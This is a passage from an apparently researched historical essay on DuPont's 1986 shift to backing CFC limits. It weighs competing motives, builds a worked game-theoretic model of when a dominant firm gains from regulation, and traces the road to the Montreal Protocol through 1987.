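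In 1986 DuPont supported a limit on CFCs but gave no figure or date for it. It did not support a phaseout or any cut. Its statement warned of significant ozone loss if emissions rose to three to five times their level at the time. At 6% a year, about the rate at which output of the two main CFCs was growing, emissions would have reached that range in 19 to 28 years. A reader could take "limit" to mean a freeze, which DuPont's own scientists had recommended, or a somewhat higher ceiling. The company also repeated that current emissions posed no immediate hazard. If that was right, the condition for its 1975 pledge to stop production had not been met.

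DuPont still held this position a year later, when governments adopted the Montreal Protocol. Its spokeswoman Cathy Forte said the treaty did not need to impose cutbacks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *46 Nations Agree on Pact to Protect Ozone Layer*. Maxwell and Briscoe write that the company eventually supported the protocol. They say DuPont officials would have liked a transition of 20 to 30 years, while the EPA was pressing for a complete phaseout within ten.

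In a part of the statement that has had less attention, DuPont asked the EPA to set up a committee of CFC makers, users, environmental groups and federal agencies to negotiate a common position. The State Department could take this position into the treaty talks, and any further American rules would be "consistent with international agreements." DuPont was in effect asking the EPA not to regulate ahead of other countries.

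### What substitutes DuPont had

DuPont also wrote that substitutes could be on sale in volume in "roughly five years" if the necessary incentives existed. Maxwell and Briscoe report that European producers suspected a technical breakthrough behind the announcement. A similar story, that DuPont already had a finished substitute, is still common.

DuPont had a list of promising compounds. The best known was HFC-134a, a possible replacement for CFC-12 in refrigerators and car air conditioners. Sherwood Rowland, one of the two chemists behind the 1974 hypothesis, wrote in the EPA Journal that several companies' research had led to patents on it and that it shared many of CFC-12's industrial properties. But no one yet made it on a large scale. Since several firms held patents, DuPont would gain no special advantage from knowing about the molecule unless it was the first to learn to make it cheaply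 and in bulk.

HCFC-22 was already in mass production, but other candidates were much further from the market. McSpotlight's *Day 011* (1994), a transcript of a London court hearing, includes a passage read aloud from a plastics trade magazine. It gives DuPont's first impressions of several "soft" CFCs, the trade's name for compounds that do less harm to ozone. According to the passage, some were too toxic, HCFC-141b could blow foam but raised worries about fire, and HCFC-124 had no manufacturing process. The transcript does not date the article, so it may describe the situation a year or two after 1986.

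DuPont said it still had to complete toxicity tests, design and build plants, and wait for manufacturers to change the equipment that would use the new compounds. These steps cost far more than finding the molecules had. Maxwell and Briscoe put the capital needed at hundreds of millions of dollars for each substitute. A year after the announcement, Forte told the Los Angeles Times that DuPont had spent $15 million looking for alternatives. That figure is hard to reconcile with the $70 million that the trade press reported for the 1970s alone. Forte may have counted only the revived program, or the older figure may be too high. Either way, $15 million would have covered only a small part of the cost of a plant.

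The forecasts also suggest that the work was at an early stage. In September 1986 DuPont said substitutes would take about five years. In September 1987 Forte said five to seven, with prices two to five times those of CFCs. In March 1988 DuPont officials told the Los Angeles Times that substitutes for the key uses, mainly refrigeration, were still at least five years away. The estimate had not fallen partly because the first forecast was conditional, and DuPont could argue that the five years began only when a treaty supplied the incentives. But a company with a finished product would not have needed the condition. As late as April 1989 the General Accounting Office, which audits for Congress, found chemical producers still testing the alternatives, on their own and in two joint international programs (*EPA's Safety Assessment of Substitutes for Ozone-Depleting Chemicals and Legal Issues*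 (1989)).

Saying that DuPont had substitutes "in view" in 1986 should mean that its chemists could name the likely compounds and had a fair idea of the remaining steps. They did not know whether every compound would pass its safety tests, or what it would cost to make. DuPont was in roughly the position of a drug company with a molecule that works in the laboratory but no long-term trials and no factory. Even so, a company with no idea how to replace its product would have found it much harder to accept a limit.

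### Profit from substitutes

The evidence about DuPont's motives is uneven. Glas and Barnett made their statements in 1986, but they wrote them for the public. The accounts of what managers privately thought come mostly from interviews and testimony given after the company had become known as an environmental leader, when everyone involved had reason to remember the decision favorably.

Maxwell and Briscoe are the main proponents of the profit explanation, although they combine it with others. In their account, CFC-11 and CFC-12 earned little, while substitutes would be specialty chemicals, made in smaller amounts by fewer firms and sold at higher margins. If substitutes replaced only 40% of the tonnage but sold for three times the price, total revenue would still rise by 20%. But the market for substitutes depended on governments restricting CFCs. Maxwell and Briscoe argue that DuPont expected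 its research skills to give it an edge in that market.

DuPont asked only for a limit on CFCs, not a phaseout, but this could still fit this motive because a freeze would also have opened a market for substitutes. If demand kept growing at 6% a year while supply stood still, after ten years buyers would want 79% more CFCs than producers could sell. Higher prices would remove some of this excess demand, and substitutes would have to meet the rest. Maxwell and Briscoe say that DuPont understood this and saw a global freeze as the first step toward new chemicals, because customers with growing businesses would not stay with a product that might run short.

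The timing fits less well. CFC margins had been poor since the late 1970s, and DuPont already knew about many of the compounds by 1980, yet it fought the EPA's cap that year and then stopped funding the research. A motive present in both 1980 and 1986 can't by itself explain why the company opposed a limit in one year and supported one in the other. A firm that switched sides to win a new market would also probably have invested heavily beforehand, but DuPont seems to have restarted its program only in 1986, the date Falkner gives.

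The campaign report *Du Pont* quotes Glas on how large the market for substitutes could be, but the remark is undated, so it can't show what Glas was thinking in September 1986. Another version of the profit story is that DuPont gave up CFCs because its patents on them were running out. Company officials told Maxwell and Briscoe that patents had no influence on the decision. This is plausible, because CFC-12 went on sale in 1930 and American patents then lasted 17 years, so the basic ones must have expired decades earlier.

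So the profit motive probably made a limit easier for DuPont to accept once some limit looked likely, but it is a much weaker explanation for when the company changed its mind.

### Fear of a rule for American companies only

The Alliance was open about this fear. Barnett wrote in the EPA Journal that one of its original goals was to prevent an unwarranted "unilateral domestic regulatory program" that would hurt American industry and benefit its foreign competitors. DuPont had already lost sales to Europe after the spray-can ban. An American cut close to the 85% EPA officials were discussing would have eliminated most of DuPont's home market for CFCs while ICI and Atochem carried on as before.

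If this explanation is right, DuPont should have moved after the threat of a domestic rule became credible but before the EPA committed to one, and it should have asked for an international limit and tried to tie American rules to it. DuPont did all of these things. The judge approved the timetable in May, DuPont's scientists began their review in June, and the announcements came in September, seven months before the EPA's first deadline and about ten weeks before formal treaty talks opened in Geneva. Maxwell and Briscoe add that Steed and Kevin Fay, the director of the Alliance, believed strict domestic regulation was inevitable unless the industry acted to prevent it.

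The behavior of the Alliance's other members also supports this view. Most of them bought CFCs and sold none. Under any limit, a company like York would pay more for refrigerant and have to redesign its machines, and it would earn nothing from selling substitutes. Profit therefore can't explain why such companies would support a limit. Fear of an American rule can, because a refrigerator maker in Ohio would suffer if its rivals in Japan could still buy cheap CFCs. This evidence would be stronger if the users had reached their position alone, but DuPont worked through the Alliance to win them over, and they agreed to a weaker position than the one DuPont then announced.

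European producers could read the same atmospheric science as DuPont, and Maxwell and Briscoe think they had the same long-term interest in selling substitutes. But no European court had given a regulator a deadline, and the producers accepted limits reluctantly, and only ones that left room for some growth. The missing deadline may not fully explain their reluctance, since they still had a large spray-can business to protect, which DuPont had lost.

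NRDC claims some credit for this, saying in *Clean Air Warrior*, a later recollection, that its settlement provided "important leverage" at home and abroad. The recollection gives the EPA's deadline as 1986, but the State Department memo shows that it was 1987. The National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024) goes further, describing a likelihood that the courts would compel the EPA to make unilateral cuts if there were no treaty. The documents behind this account date from 1987, so they are good evidence of what officials feared then but weaker evidence of what DuPont feared in 1986.

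The best argument against this explanation is that the threat was weaker than it looked. The courts could have forced cuts on DuPont only if the EPA first decided against regulating, NRDC sued again, and judges who normally defer to the agency overruled it. The president had also campaigned against regulation. But the head of the EPA plainly wanted to act, and the agency could regulate without a court order. If supporting a vague international limit cost DuPont little, even a moderate chance of a harsh American rule would have justified that support. Of the five explanations, this one seems to fit the timing best.

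### New science

DuPont has always said that it changed its position because of the science. In December 1986 the newsletter editor Peter Montague reported that a company spokesman attributed the change to recent findings that CFCs destroy ozone and to the 40% drop in ozone over the South Pole. After the company had decided to phase out CFCs, Glas wrote more generally in *Du Pont's position on CFCs* that its position had evolved with the best available scientific information.

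The June review supports this. DuPont's own scientists recommended a limit, and management accepted their advice. The main change was in the production forecast. In the early 1980s total output was flat, and the models predicted little harm if it stayed flat. By the middle of the decade, refrigeration, car air conditioning and foams had more than made up for the lost spray-can market, and the company expected growth of several percent a year to continue indefinitely. With that growth, the same models predicted serious ozone loss.

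A freeze was also defensible given the models of the time. In a comparison for the treaty talks, UNEP calculated that a true global freeze on the main CFCs and two related fire-fighting gases, at or below the levels projected for 1990, would keep global ozone loss under 2% by 2050. The projected loss was this low, even though a freeze would let chlorine build up for a century or more, because the models also included other gases, such as methane, whose growth was expected to offset part of the damage. If DuPont had wanted only to follow the models, it would have asked for roughly what its scientists recommended.

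The September statement doesn't match the spokesman's version very well, though. DuPont did not mention the Antarctic ozone hole in it. The company wrote that measurements showed no persistent change in total global ozone over 20 years and that the uncertainties remained large. It argued that an adequate understanding was still many years away and that no one could yet name a safe rate of growth, so it was sensible to stop emissions from growing in the meantime. DuPont was now using uncertainty as a reason for a limit, after using it in the 1970s as a reason to wait.

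That change is understandable, because the earlier argument depended on the wait being short. In 1980 the Alliance had asked for at least three to five years of research. By 1986 DuPont was saying that the answers could take decades, and waiting that long while production grew was a very different risk from waiting a few years while it was flat.

McFarland took part in the review, but his later testimony to Congress, *Statement of Mack McFarland, Ph.D.* (McFarland, 2007), starts the story in 1988 and leaves out 1986. He credits the scientific consensus for DuPont's decision to give up CFCs, and repeats the common mistake that DuPont invented them. The testimony reads as a company's view of its own record and shouldn't carry much weight as evidence of what happened in 1986.

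Science and the fear of regulation are hard to separate as motives because the Clean Air Act linked them. Any evidence that could convince Steed and McFarland could also convince the EPA, and would make it harder for the agency to defend doing nothing. European producers had access to much the same models and were less concerned by the results, which is the main reason to think that science was not enough. The main argument that it did matter is that without the ozone hole and the new growth forecasts, the EPA would have had a much weaker case for a strict rule, and DuPont would have had less to fear.

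### Liability and reputation

A company might also back limits to avoid lawsuits or bad publicity, and the possible harm was large enough to worry a company's lawyers. A dermatologist writing in the EPA Journal cited an EPA study that projected 40 million skin cancers over the next 88 years, and as many as 800,000 deaths, if the trends in ozone-depleting chemicals continued. But a patient who sued would have had to show that ozone loss had caused that particular cancer, even though ordinary sunlight causes so many, and that DuPont's gas had caused the ozone loss. Nothing in the 1986 statements, or in later accounts by DuPont's managers, suggests that such suits influenced the decision.

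There is more evidence that DuPont was concerned about its reputation, but it comes from 1988. According to Maxwell and Briscoe, a DuPont vice-president named Malloy argued that year for announcing a phaseout before other producers did, so that DuPont would get most of the credit. In 1986, by contrast, the company let the Alliance speak first and then issued a cautious statement that denied any immediate danger. A firm seeking public credit would be unlikely to act this way. DuPont may still have wanted to avoid looking like the last defender of CFCs, especially after NRDC began comparing the ozone problem to Chernobyl that spring, but this is a guess.

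### Predictable rules

Chemical plants take years to build and decades to pay for, so a producer may care as much about knowing what the rules will be as about how strict they are. Parts of the 1986 statement are consistent with this. DuPont stressed the long lead time for substitutes and asked for a negotiating committee on which it would have a seat. The company had also been hurt in the 1970s, when the market and the rules for spray cans changed quickly.

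The users wanted the same thing for a different reason. Refrigerators last for many years and need servicing, and Maxwell and Briscoe say the users mainly wanted to fit any change into their normal cycle of new models without making existing machines obsolete. A slow international schedule would allow this, but a sudden American rule might not.

DuPont had wanted predictable rules all along, just as it had wanted profit, so that wish alone doesn't explain the reversal. But its old policy of asking for delay stopped providing predictability in 1986. While the EPA was doing nothing, DuPont could fairly safely expect to keep running its plants and selling CFCs. Once the agency had a deadline, continued opposition meant waiting until November 1987 to learn whether there would be a rule and how harsh it would be. A treaty that DuPont had helped to shape would remove much of that uncertainty. The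 wish for predictability is therefore hard to tell apart from the fear of an American rule, and the 1986 documents don't really show which motive drove the decision. The one detail that counts against predictability as the motive is that DuPont left the specific limit and schedule to the negotiators, though a company that cared mostly about certainty would have had good reason to propose them.

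## When a dominant firm gains from regulation: a worked model

The explanations for DuPont's reversal differ over how much the company expected to earn under each possible rule and how likely it thought each rule was. A small model with invented numbers helps to tell these explanations apart. Nothing in it is specific to chemicals, so it could also describe an AI developer.

### When support pays

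Let N be a firm's profit with no rule, G its profit under a global rule, and U its profit under a unilateral rule that binds the firm but not its foreign rivals. Assume that N > G > U, so the firm most prefers no rule but would rather be regulated along with its rivals than alone.

Suppose that if the firm supports a global rule, it gets G for certain. If it opposes the rule, the global talks fail. Its own government then imposes a unilateral rule with probability p, and otherwise does nothing. The firm's expected profit from opposing is:

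pU + (1 − p)N = N − p(N − U)

Support pays when G is larger than this, which rearranges to:

p > (N − G)/(N − U)

The numerator is what the firm gives up by accepting a global rule instead of none, and the denominator is what it loses if its opposition backfires.

Take N = 100, G = 80 and U = 40. The threshold is 20/60, or one third. If the firm puts the chance of a unilateral rule at 20%, opposing is worth 88 on average, which is more than G, so it opposes. If the chance rises to 50%, opposing is worth 70, which is less than G, so the firm switches sides even though its costs, products and view of the science have not changed.

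If the firm can sell substitutes under the global rule and this raises G to 95, the threshold falls to 5/60, or about 8%. (A unilateral rule would also create some demand for substitutes. If that raised U to 55, the threshold would be 11%.) A higher U raises the threshold. With G back at 80 and U at 70, the firm would back the global rule only if it put the chance of a unilateral rule above two thirds. DuPont had already been through the American spray-can ban, so it had good reason to think U was low.

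If substitutes raise G above N, to 110 for example, the numerator becomes negative. The firm then supports the global rule whatever p is, even if its own government would never regulate.

This gives a rough way to tell the profit explanation from the fear explanation. If G had been above N all along, the EPA's court deadline should have made no difference to DuPont. The company moved soon after the threat of regulation grew, which suggests that G was somewhat below N, although DuPont's estimate of G may also have risen between 1980 and 1986.

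DuPont's opposition to the EPA's cap in 1980 fits the model too. Governments were not yet negotiating a treaty, so supporting the cap would have meant asking for limits that applied only in the U.S.

### How a leader's statement can move a follower

A smaller firm that cannot affect whether governments adopt a rule can start work on a substitute now at a cost of 10. The work returns 30 if they adopt a global rule and nothing if they don't. If the firm estimates the chance of a global rule at r, it invests when 30r > 10, or when r is above one third. The leader's threshold is also one third, but only by coincidence, because it applies to p, the chance of a unilateral rule if the leader opposes a global one.

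If the follower puts r at 20%, it would lose 4 on average by investing. If the leader then announces its support and the follower raises its estimate to 50%, it would gain 5 on average. The leader has changed the follower's decision without paying it or sharing any technology. Once the follower has spent its 10, it also has a reason to lobby for the rule, since it collects the 30 only if the rule is adopted.

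With several followers, the leader's statement can cause tipping, where each firm that invests prompts the next. Say three firms can each invest 10, for returns of 30, 20 and 15 if regulation passes. They will invest once they put the chance of regulation above 33%, 50% and 67% respectively. The leader's statement raises everyone's estimate from 20% to 40%, so the first firm invests and starts lobbying. That raises the estimate to 55%, which brings in the second firm, whose lobbying raises it to 70% and brings in the third. If the statement had raised the estimate only to 30%, no firm would have invested. The same statement can therefore have a large effect or none, depending on what the other firms already expected.

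Followers should also ask how much the statement cost the leader. In *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* (*Regulation*, 2003), the economist Thomas Lyon argues that a voluntary step can persuade politicians better than lobbying because it shows them that compliance is affordable. His example is DuPont's 1988 decision to give up CFCs. The 1986 statement committed the company to much less, so it was weaker evidence that compliance was affordable. It may still have raised expectations of a rule, because the largest opponent had dropped its opposition.

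### Why a foreign rival may prefer a unilateral rule

A foreign rival ranks the same three outcomes differently. Suppose it earns 70 at home and 30 from exports without any rule, for a total of 100, and a global rule would cut this to 80. If only the leader's country regulates, the rival takes some of the leader's customers and its exports rise to 50, for a total of 120. The rival will therefore oppose a global rule but welcome regulation by the leader's government alone, which is the worst outcome for the leader.

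Trade restrictions can change this. Suppose the countries that adopt the rule stop buying the product, and goods made with it, from countries that stay out. If the rival had been selling all its exports to those countries, it would earn 70 if its government stayed out and 80 if its government joined. If it had been selling them only half its exports, it would still earn 95 if its government stayed out. In this example, the restriction makes joining more profitable for the rival only when the participating countries buy more than 80% of its exports, so the restriction gets stronger as more countries join.

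The Montreal Protocol restricted trade with countries outside it, but CFCs only partly fit this example. The big producers sold so little in each other's home markets that an American ban on importing CFCs would probably not have hurt ICI or Atochem much. A ban on importing refrigerators or cars that contained CFCs would instead have threatened the foreign manufacturers of those products, who could have pressed their own governments to join.

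Some country also has to be willing to enforce the restriction. Birdal argues in *Political Economy of Environmental Protection* that the United States had enough at stake to do so, and the power to punish countries that stayed out.

### Raising rivals' costs

G can exceed N even though a rule adds to the firm's costs. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, explain how this can happen in a market with one dominant firm and many small rivals that each take the market price as given. The dominant firm serves the demand its rivals leave unmet, called its residual demand. When a rule raises the rivals' costs, they supply less at any given price, so the dominant firm can charge more for the same output.

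In the model, the dominant firm gains if the rule raises its residual demand curve by more than its average cost, measured at the output it was already producing. Profit is the gap between price and average cost, multiplied by output, so profit at that output rises if price rises more than average cost. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because the firm can usually gain a little more by adjusting its output.

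How far the price rises depends mainly on the buyers. Let F be the increase in the rivals' marginal cost (the cost of making one more unit) and D the increase in the dominant firm's average cost. Let s be the dominant firm's market share, and let e and f measure how strongly demand and the rivals' supply respond to price. The condition is then:

F × 1/(1 + e/((1 − s)f)) > D

Suppose the dominant firm sells 50 units, half the market, and the rule adds 3 to its rivals' marginal cost and 1 to its own average cost. If buyers must have the product at any price, e is zero and the price rises by the full 3. The firm then makes an extra 2 on each unit, or 100 in all. If demand is as elastic as the rivals' supply, only one third of the rivals' added cost passes into the price. The price rises by 1, and the firm gains nothing if it still sells 50 units. Among CFC buyers, refrigerator makers were closer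 to the first case and spray-can companies to the second.

A very large market share may help a firm get the rule it wants, but it reduces what the firm gains from burdening its rivals. If the dominant firm has 90% of the market instead of half, and e still equals f, the fraction in the formula falls from one third to one eleventh, because the rivals have so little output to lose.

Unlike selling below cost to drive rivals out, this strategy does not require the firm to lose money first, and the firm can profit even if every rival survives. *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs*, by Hviid and Olczak, traces an early example to the economist Oliver Williamson. In American coal mining, an industry-wide wage contract raised costs more for small mines that relied on labor than for large, mechanized ones.

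A freeze on CFCs doesn't fit the theory neatly, because it would limit every producer's output and raise the price they all receive. Salop and Scheffman (1986), in *Cost-Raising Strategies*, show that rivals' profits can rise along with the dominant firm's, and note that "collusive" may then be a better word than "predatory". The windfall that the EPA later estimated would have gone to DuPont's competitors as well as to DuPont.

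DuPont could gain at its rivals' expense mainly in the market for substitutes. According to Maxwell and Briscoe, the treaty benefited the large chemical companies as a group, and the main losers were small producers, especially those in developing countries.

### Who gains, who pays and who campaigns

Oye and Maxwell contrast "Stiglerian" cases, where the regulated firms gain, with "Olsonian" ones, where a few firms bear most of the cost of a rule and many people each gain a little. Those firms organize better than the people who benefit, so they keep trying to weaken the rule, and it tends not to last.

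Oye and Maxwell propose compensating those who lose from regulation. In the model, a payment of 15 to a firm with G = 80 lowers its threshold from 33% to 8%, exactly as substitute sales did. Free production permits, an option under the EPA's 1980 plan, would have worked as such a payment.

A firm that supports a rule only because it fears a unilateral one has reason to seek repeal if that threat fades, since N is still larger than G. Investment in substitutes can remove that reason. Once the firm has built the new plants, repeal would leave them idle, so N is lower than before and may be lower than G.

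Environmental groups also belong in the story. In 1983, the economist Bruce Yandle, then executive director of the Federal Trade Commission, gave the best-known account of alliances between campaigners and businesses. His *Bootleggers and Baptists* points out that Baptists supported Sunday bar-closing laws for moral reasons, while bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, supported the same laws because they shut down the competition.

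Yandle returned to the theory in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), arguing that lasting social regulation needs both groups and that the bootleggers care most about the details. They want to stop bars from selling alcohol on Sundays without stopping people from drinking. A 1977 American law, for example, required new coal-fired power plants to install scrubbers, which clean the exhaust, even if the plants burned clean coal. The law pleased most environmental groups, as well as producers of dirty coal in the eastern states, because their western competitors lost their main advantage.

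Maxwell and Briscoe see a similar coalition of "the green and the greedy" behind the ozone treaty. But a bootlegger is a firm with G above N, which wants the law even when the firm faces no threat. If DuPont's G was below its N, campaigners mattered to it instead because they raised p, as NRDC did when it sued the EPA. Raising p can win a firm's support for a rule it would rather not have.

Yandle's theory is also hard to test. Almost every rule makes somebody richer, so finding a business that profited from a rule doesn't show that it got the rule passed. Yandle remarks that people who have heard the theory seem to see bootleggers and Baptists everywhere, which is a reason to be careful with it.

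### Innovation as a way to change the rule

In the models so far, the firm's technology is fixed when governments choose a rule. Puller (2006), in *The strategic use of innovation to influence regulatory standards*, lets the technology and the rule affect each other. A regulator announces a future standard, and firms decide how much to spend on making compliance cheaper. The regulator then revises the standard based on the results, and the firms compete.

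A firm that innovates in this setting makes a stricter standard more likely. It has to weigh the resulting increase in its own costs, which Puller calls the ratchet effect, against the increase in its rivals' costs.

In Puller's numerical example, a monopolist that knows the regulator can revise the standard doesn't innovate, because it has no rivals to hurt, and the regulator settles for a 77% cut in pollution per unit of output. If the regulator can commit to a standard in advance, the monopolist innovates and the cut is 90%. With two equal firms, commitment hardly matters, and the cut is 97% without it and 98% with it. Each firm has a reason to innovate even without commitment, since if it held back, the other could innovate and raise the first firm's costs. But this incentive works only if firms can keep their technology to themselves. When 80% or more of each advance leaks to the other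 firm, neither innovates.

When one firm finds compliance harder than the other, the leader's incentive to innovate depends on the size of the gap. If the gap is small, the leader has almost no reason to innovate more, because the regulator eases the standard to keep the weaker firm competitive. If the gap is larger, the leader innovates heavily to drive its rival out of the market. If it is very large, the regulator gives up on regulating. Puller warns that these results depend on the particular numbers and functions chosen, so they show that these outcomes are possible but give little evidence of how common they are.

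Puller's best real example is the oil company Unocal, which told California regulators in 1991 that it had found a cheap way to make cleaner gasoline, without mentioning that it had applied for a patent. The state adopted a standard that overlapped with Unocal's patent claims, and courts later allowed Unocal to collect 5.75 cents a gallon from refiners that infringed the patent.

The evidence on DuPont is weaker. Puller relies mostly on the opinions of policy analysts and of UNEP's executive director, who said the treaty talks were really about which companies would gain an edge. Puller also notes that ICI invested heavily in alternatives, so DuPont was not clearly ahead of its most important European rival. In the model, the firm innovates before the regulator tightens the standard, but DuPont asked for a limit when its program had barely restarted.

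The ratchet effect may fit the early 1980s better. A finished substitute would have made it harder for DuPont to argue that limits on CFCs cost too much, so the company had one more reason not to finish it. But there is no evidence that its managers thought this way.

In Grey's (2017) *Corporate lobbying for environmental protection*, the firm also invests first, then lobbies for a high emissions tax to take market share from a rival that kept the old technology. Grey's main result is that the firm may invest only because it can lobby, and the government may act only because the firm supports it. DuPont is Grey's leading example, but Grey dates the company's change of position to March 1988, so the model is more useful for explaining the decision to stop making CFCs than the 1986 statement.

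In *Ratcheting, Competition, and the Diffusion of Technological Change*, Amano and Ohashi (2018) study similar incentives among television makers under a program that bases future efficiency standards on the sets already on sale. A looser standard makes it easier for a firm to distinguish its products, but a tighter one can hurt its rivals.

### What the simple model leaves out

The firm in the threshold model knows p and chooses once. DuPont faced uncertain science and could change its mind later, which makes waiting attractive. Suppose p is equally likely to be 10% or 50%, and a study due next year will show which. Supporting the rule now is worth 80, and opposing it permanently is worth 82 on average. If the firm waits for the study, it can oppose the rule if p is 10%, which is worth 94, and support it if p is 50%, which is worth 80, for an average of 87. This assumes that the global rule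 will still be available next year.

So a firm may sincerely ask for more research, and even expect to support a rule eventually, while also benefiting from the delay. Its payoffs do not include the damage done in the meantime. Managers may care about that damage, but the model does not include that concern.

The model also assumes the firm decides as one person. Suppose that under a global rule the CFC business would earn 80 and another division would earn 15 from substitutes. The threshold is then 33% for the head of the CFC business and 8% for the chairman, so if p is 20%, the chairman would back the rule and the head of the CFC business would oppose it. Maxwell and Briscoe consider DuPont's internal organization as important as the technical feasibility of substitutes. Its Freon division, helped by the external affairs department, dealt closely with officials and outside groups, so it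 was probably well placed to notice when p was rising. A firm with the same payoffs but worse information might have kept fighting regulation.

Finally, support may fail to produce a global rule. If failure returns the firm to the original gamble, the threshold stays the same, because the firm loses nothing by trying. But failed support can also make a unilateral rule more likely, because the firm has admitted that limits are reasonable. Take the original numbers with p at 50%, so that opposing is worth 70. Suppose support has a 50% chance of producing a global rule, and failure raises the chance of a unilateral rule to 70%. Support is then worth 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 58, or 69, slightly less than opposing.

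DuPont ran a risk of this kind. Maxwell and Briscoe write that the case for a complete phaseout of CFCs became much stronger once the industry conceded that it could develop substitutes within five years. Even a firm that gets its global rule can't be sure G will stay the same, since governments can later tighten the limits, tax the extra profits or restrict the substitutes.

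## From DuPont's statement to the Montreal Protocol, 1986 to 1987

### The American proposal

On November 28, 1986, two months after DuPont came out in favor of a limit on CFCs, the State Department authorized its diplomats to seek something close to a ban. Richard Benedick, who led the American delegation, attached an excerpt from the authorization to a cabinet briefing, *Domestic Policy Council Meeting on Protocol to Control Ozone-Depleting Chemicals* (1987). The United States would ask for an early freeze on CFCs and on halons, related compounds containing bromine and used to put out fires. It would then seek scheduled cuts until only the uses without a substitute remained, which could mean a cut of as much as 95%. Regular scientific reviews could change the schedule.

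The officials who drafted this quoted the Alliance's statement of September 16 and described it as a reversal of the group's "previous total opposition to controls." But the Alliance had asked only for slower growth in production capacity, and DuPont for an unspecified limit, so the idea of a 95% cut could not have come from either. The officials credited the broad strategy to Lee Thomas of the EPA, who wanted to give companies a strong incentive to develop substitutes. They also mentioned the EPA's court deadline and wrote that an early treaty would spare American industry the disadvantage of a rule that applied only in the United States.

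Another reason for going so far was that developing countries could claim a fair share of the market under a permanent cap, and nobody knew how to settle such claims. If CFCs were soon going to be obsolete, countries would have much less to argue over.

The industry's shift probably made the proposal easier to defend in Washington, but it doesn't seem to have shaped the contents.

### Other American producers and their customers

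There is little evidence that DuPont changed the minds of other American producers in 1986. Producers had already accepted a mild limit, through the Alliance, ten days before DuPont's statement. Maxwell and Briscoe report that Joe Steed of DuPont also tried to persuade other producers through the Chemical Manufacturers Association, but they don't name an American company that matched DuPont's position that fall. In June 1987, Secretary of State George Shultz wrote that American industry officially favored at least a global freeze. The industry had moved toward DuPont's position by then, but it also faced a government that wanted much more than a freeze.

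Companies that used CFCs had strongly opposed limits. In 1985 a spokesman for the American plastics industry told reporters that a ban or limit "could be a disaster for our industry", according to a trade magazine read out in a London court hearing that McSpotlight transcribed. Two years later, users' reactions depended on how much CFCs affected the price of their products. Eileen Claussen of the EPA described these reactions in draft testimony from May 1987, held in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *Stratospheric Ozone (1985 to June 1987) (8 of 8)* (1987). The EPA had convened a panel of chemists, engineers and toxicologists from four countries to study substitutes. DuPont told the panel that it could eventually sell HFC-134a for $2 to $4 a pound, against about 70 cents for CFC-12. Car and refrigerator makers said they would accept a price several times higher if the new chemical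 required few changes to their equipment. For a car air conditioner holding three pounds of refrigerant, the difference would be roughly $4 to $10. Makers of foam insulation, who used CFC-11 at 60 cents a pound, said they could not afford a large increase, and DuPont expected the likely replacement to cost $1.25 to $2.50.

Falkner writes that most user industries stayed out of the ozone debate until governments had signed the treaty. So the Alliance may have helped the negotiations mainly by not organizing thousands of small businesses against them, something it could have done in 1980.

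Industry opposed going beyond a freeze, arguing that deeper cuts would require chemicals nobody could yet buy. This argument was stronger against a 50% cut than against a 20% one. Claussen's staff thought users might be able to eliminate up to 30% of CFC use cheaply with existing methods, such as packing food in paper instead of foam, recycling solvents and testing car air conditioners for leaks with a different gas. After American officials had talked to companies, Shultz wrote that industry could absorb the first 20%. The next 30% would require substitutes, but companies would have eight to twelve years to develop them.

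Companies also disagreed about timing. A White House working group noted in May 1987 that some in industry wanted a definite decision with plenty of notice, while others wanted to delay any action as long as possible. DuPont, which wanted a treaty but no cuts, was somewhere in between.

### Europe, Japan and the suspicion of secret substitutes

The first round of talks opened in Geneva on December 1, 1986, with 25 governments present. China and India did not attend. In the US State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in France to Multiple Recipients* (1986), the American delegation reported that the European Community, Japan and the Soviet Union were ready to move from their earlier positions, though it could not tell how far. The Community, with Japan's support, asked to postpone the next round from February to April. The Americans hoped to put trade restrictions in the treaty, but the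 Community wanted only to study them.

The February round in Vienna went badly. At a press conference, Benedick accused some participants of caring more about short-term profits than the environment, and blamed representatives of European chemical companies as well as governments. A New York Times report in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *Stratospheric Ozone V (1 of 12)* (1987) describes a divided European Community, with West Germany prepared to seek a 50% cut and Britain at the other extreme. The chairman of the talks expected a freeze and a 20% cut, which Benedick called "simply ridiculous."

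The European producers had some basis for suspecting that DuPont had a secret breakthrough. According to Dialogue Earth, DuPont had identified HFC-134a as a replacement in 1976 and patented a way to make it in 1980. A manager at ICI could easily have seen an American demand for a 95% cut as an attempt to take over the market.

DuPont had no finished product, and the EPA's panel found no sign that a monopoly was forming. The panel concluded that companies could make HFC-134a and the leading replacement for CFC-11 with a variety of technologies available worldwide, and that competition would hold prices down. It thought the new chemicals could reach the market within six years if regulation raised CFC prices enough. Even some American officials doubted that a supply of HFC-134a existed. In March 1987 the Commerce Department complained that the EPA's plans depended on this "mysterious substance",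 which was supposed to come from an unnamed company outside the five known producers. The EPA would hardly have needed to cite an outside supplier if DuPont had been ready to sell HFC-134a.

The suspicion was mistaken, but it may have made DuPont's support for a treaty less persuasive in Europe, because it gave producers who believed it a new reason to oppose the treaty.

European governments changed their position anyway. By the spring the Community had proposed a freeze followed by an automatic 20% cut, and had agreed to consider a further 30% cut. According to Falkner, the French producer Atochem opposed the treaty until the end of the negotiations, so the Community went further than at least one of its main producers wanted. This makes it hard to argue that DuPont won over European governments by first persuading European companies.

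Japan, like the Community and the Soviet Union, initially wanted the treaty to cover only CFC-11 and CFC-12. It later accepted CFC-113 as well, according to the US State Department's *Domestic Policy Council Proposed Guidance for Ozone Protocol Negotiations*. This was presumably a real concession, because electronics firms relied heavily on that solvent. Benedick wrote in June 1987 that both Japan and West Germany had said American lobbying led them to rethink their positions. He was in charge of that lobbying, so his account is not independent, but a claim that DuPont influenced Japan would still need separate evidence.

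### The dispute inside the Reagan administration

Most of the later argument was about a draft that the chairman of the talks circulated in April 1987. The draft would freeze CFCs within two years of the treaty's entry into force and cut them by 20% after four years. A further 30% cut would take effect either after six years, if a majority of the parties voted for it, or after eight years, unless two thirds voted against it.

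Countries that disliked the cut could block it under the first version by denying it a majority, but under the second they would have to persuade two thirds of the parties to cancel it. A company deciding whether to build a plant to make substitutes would be much safer with the second version, even though the cut came two years later. Thomas wanted the second version because he thought companies needed both time and certainty.

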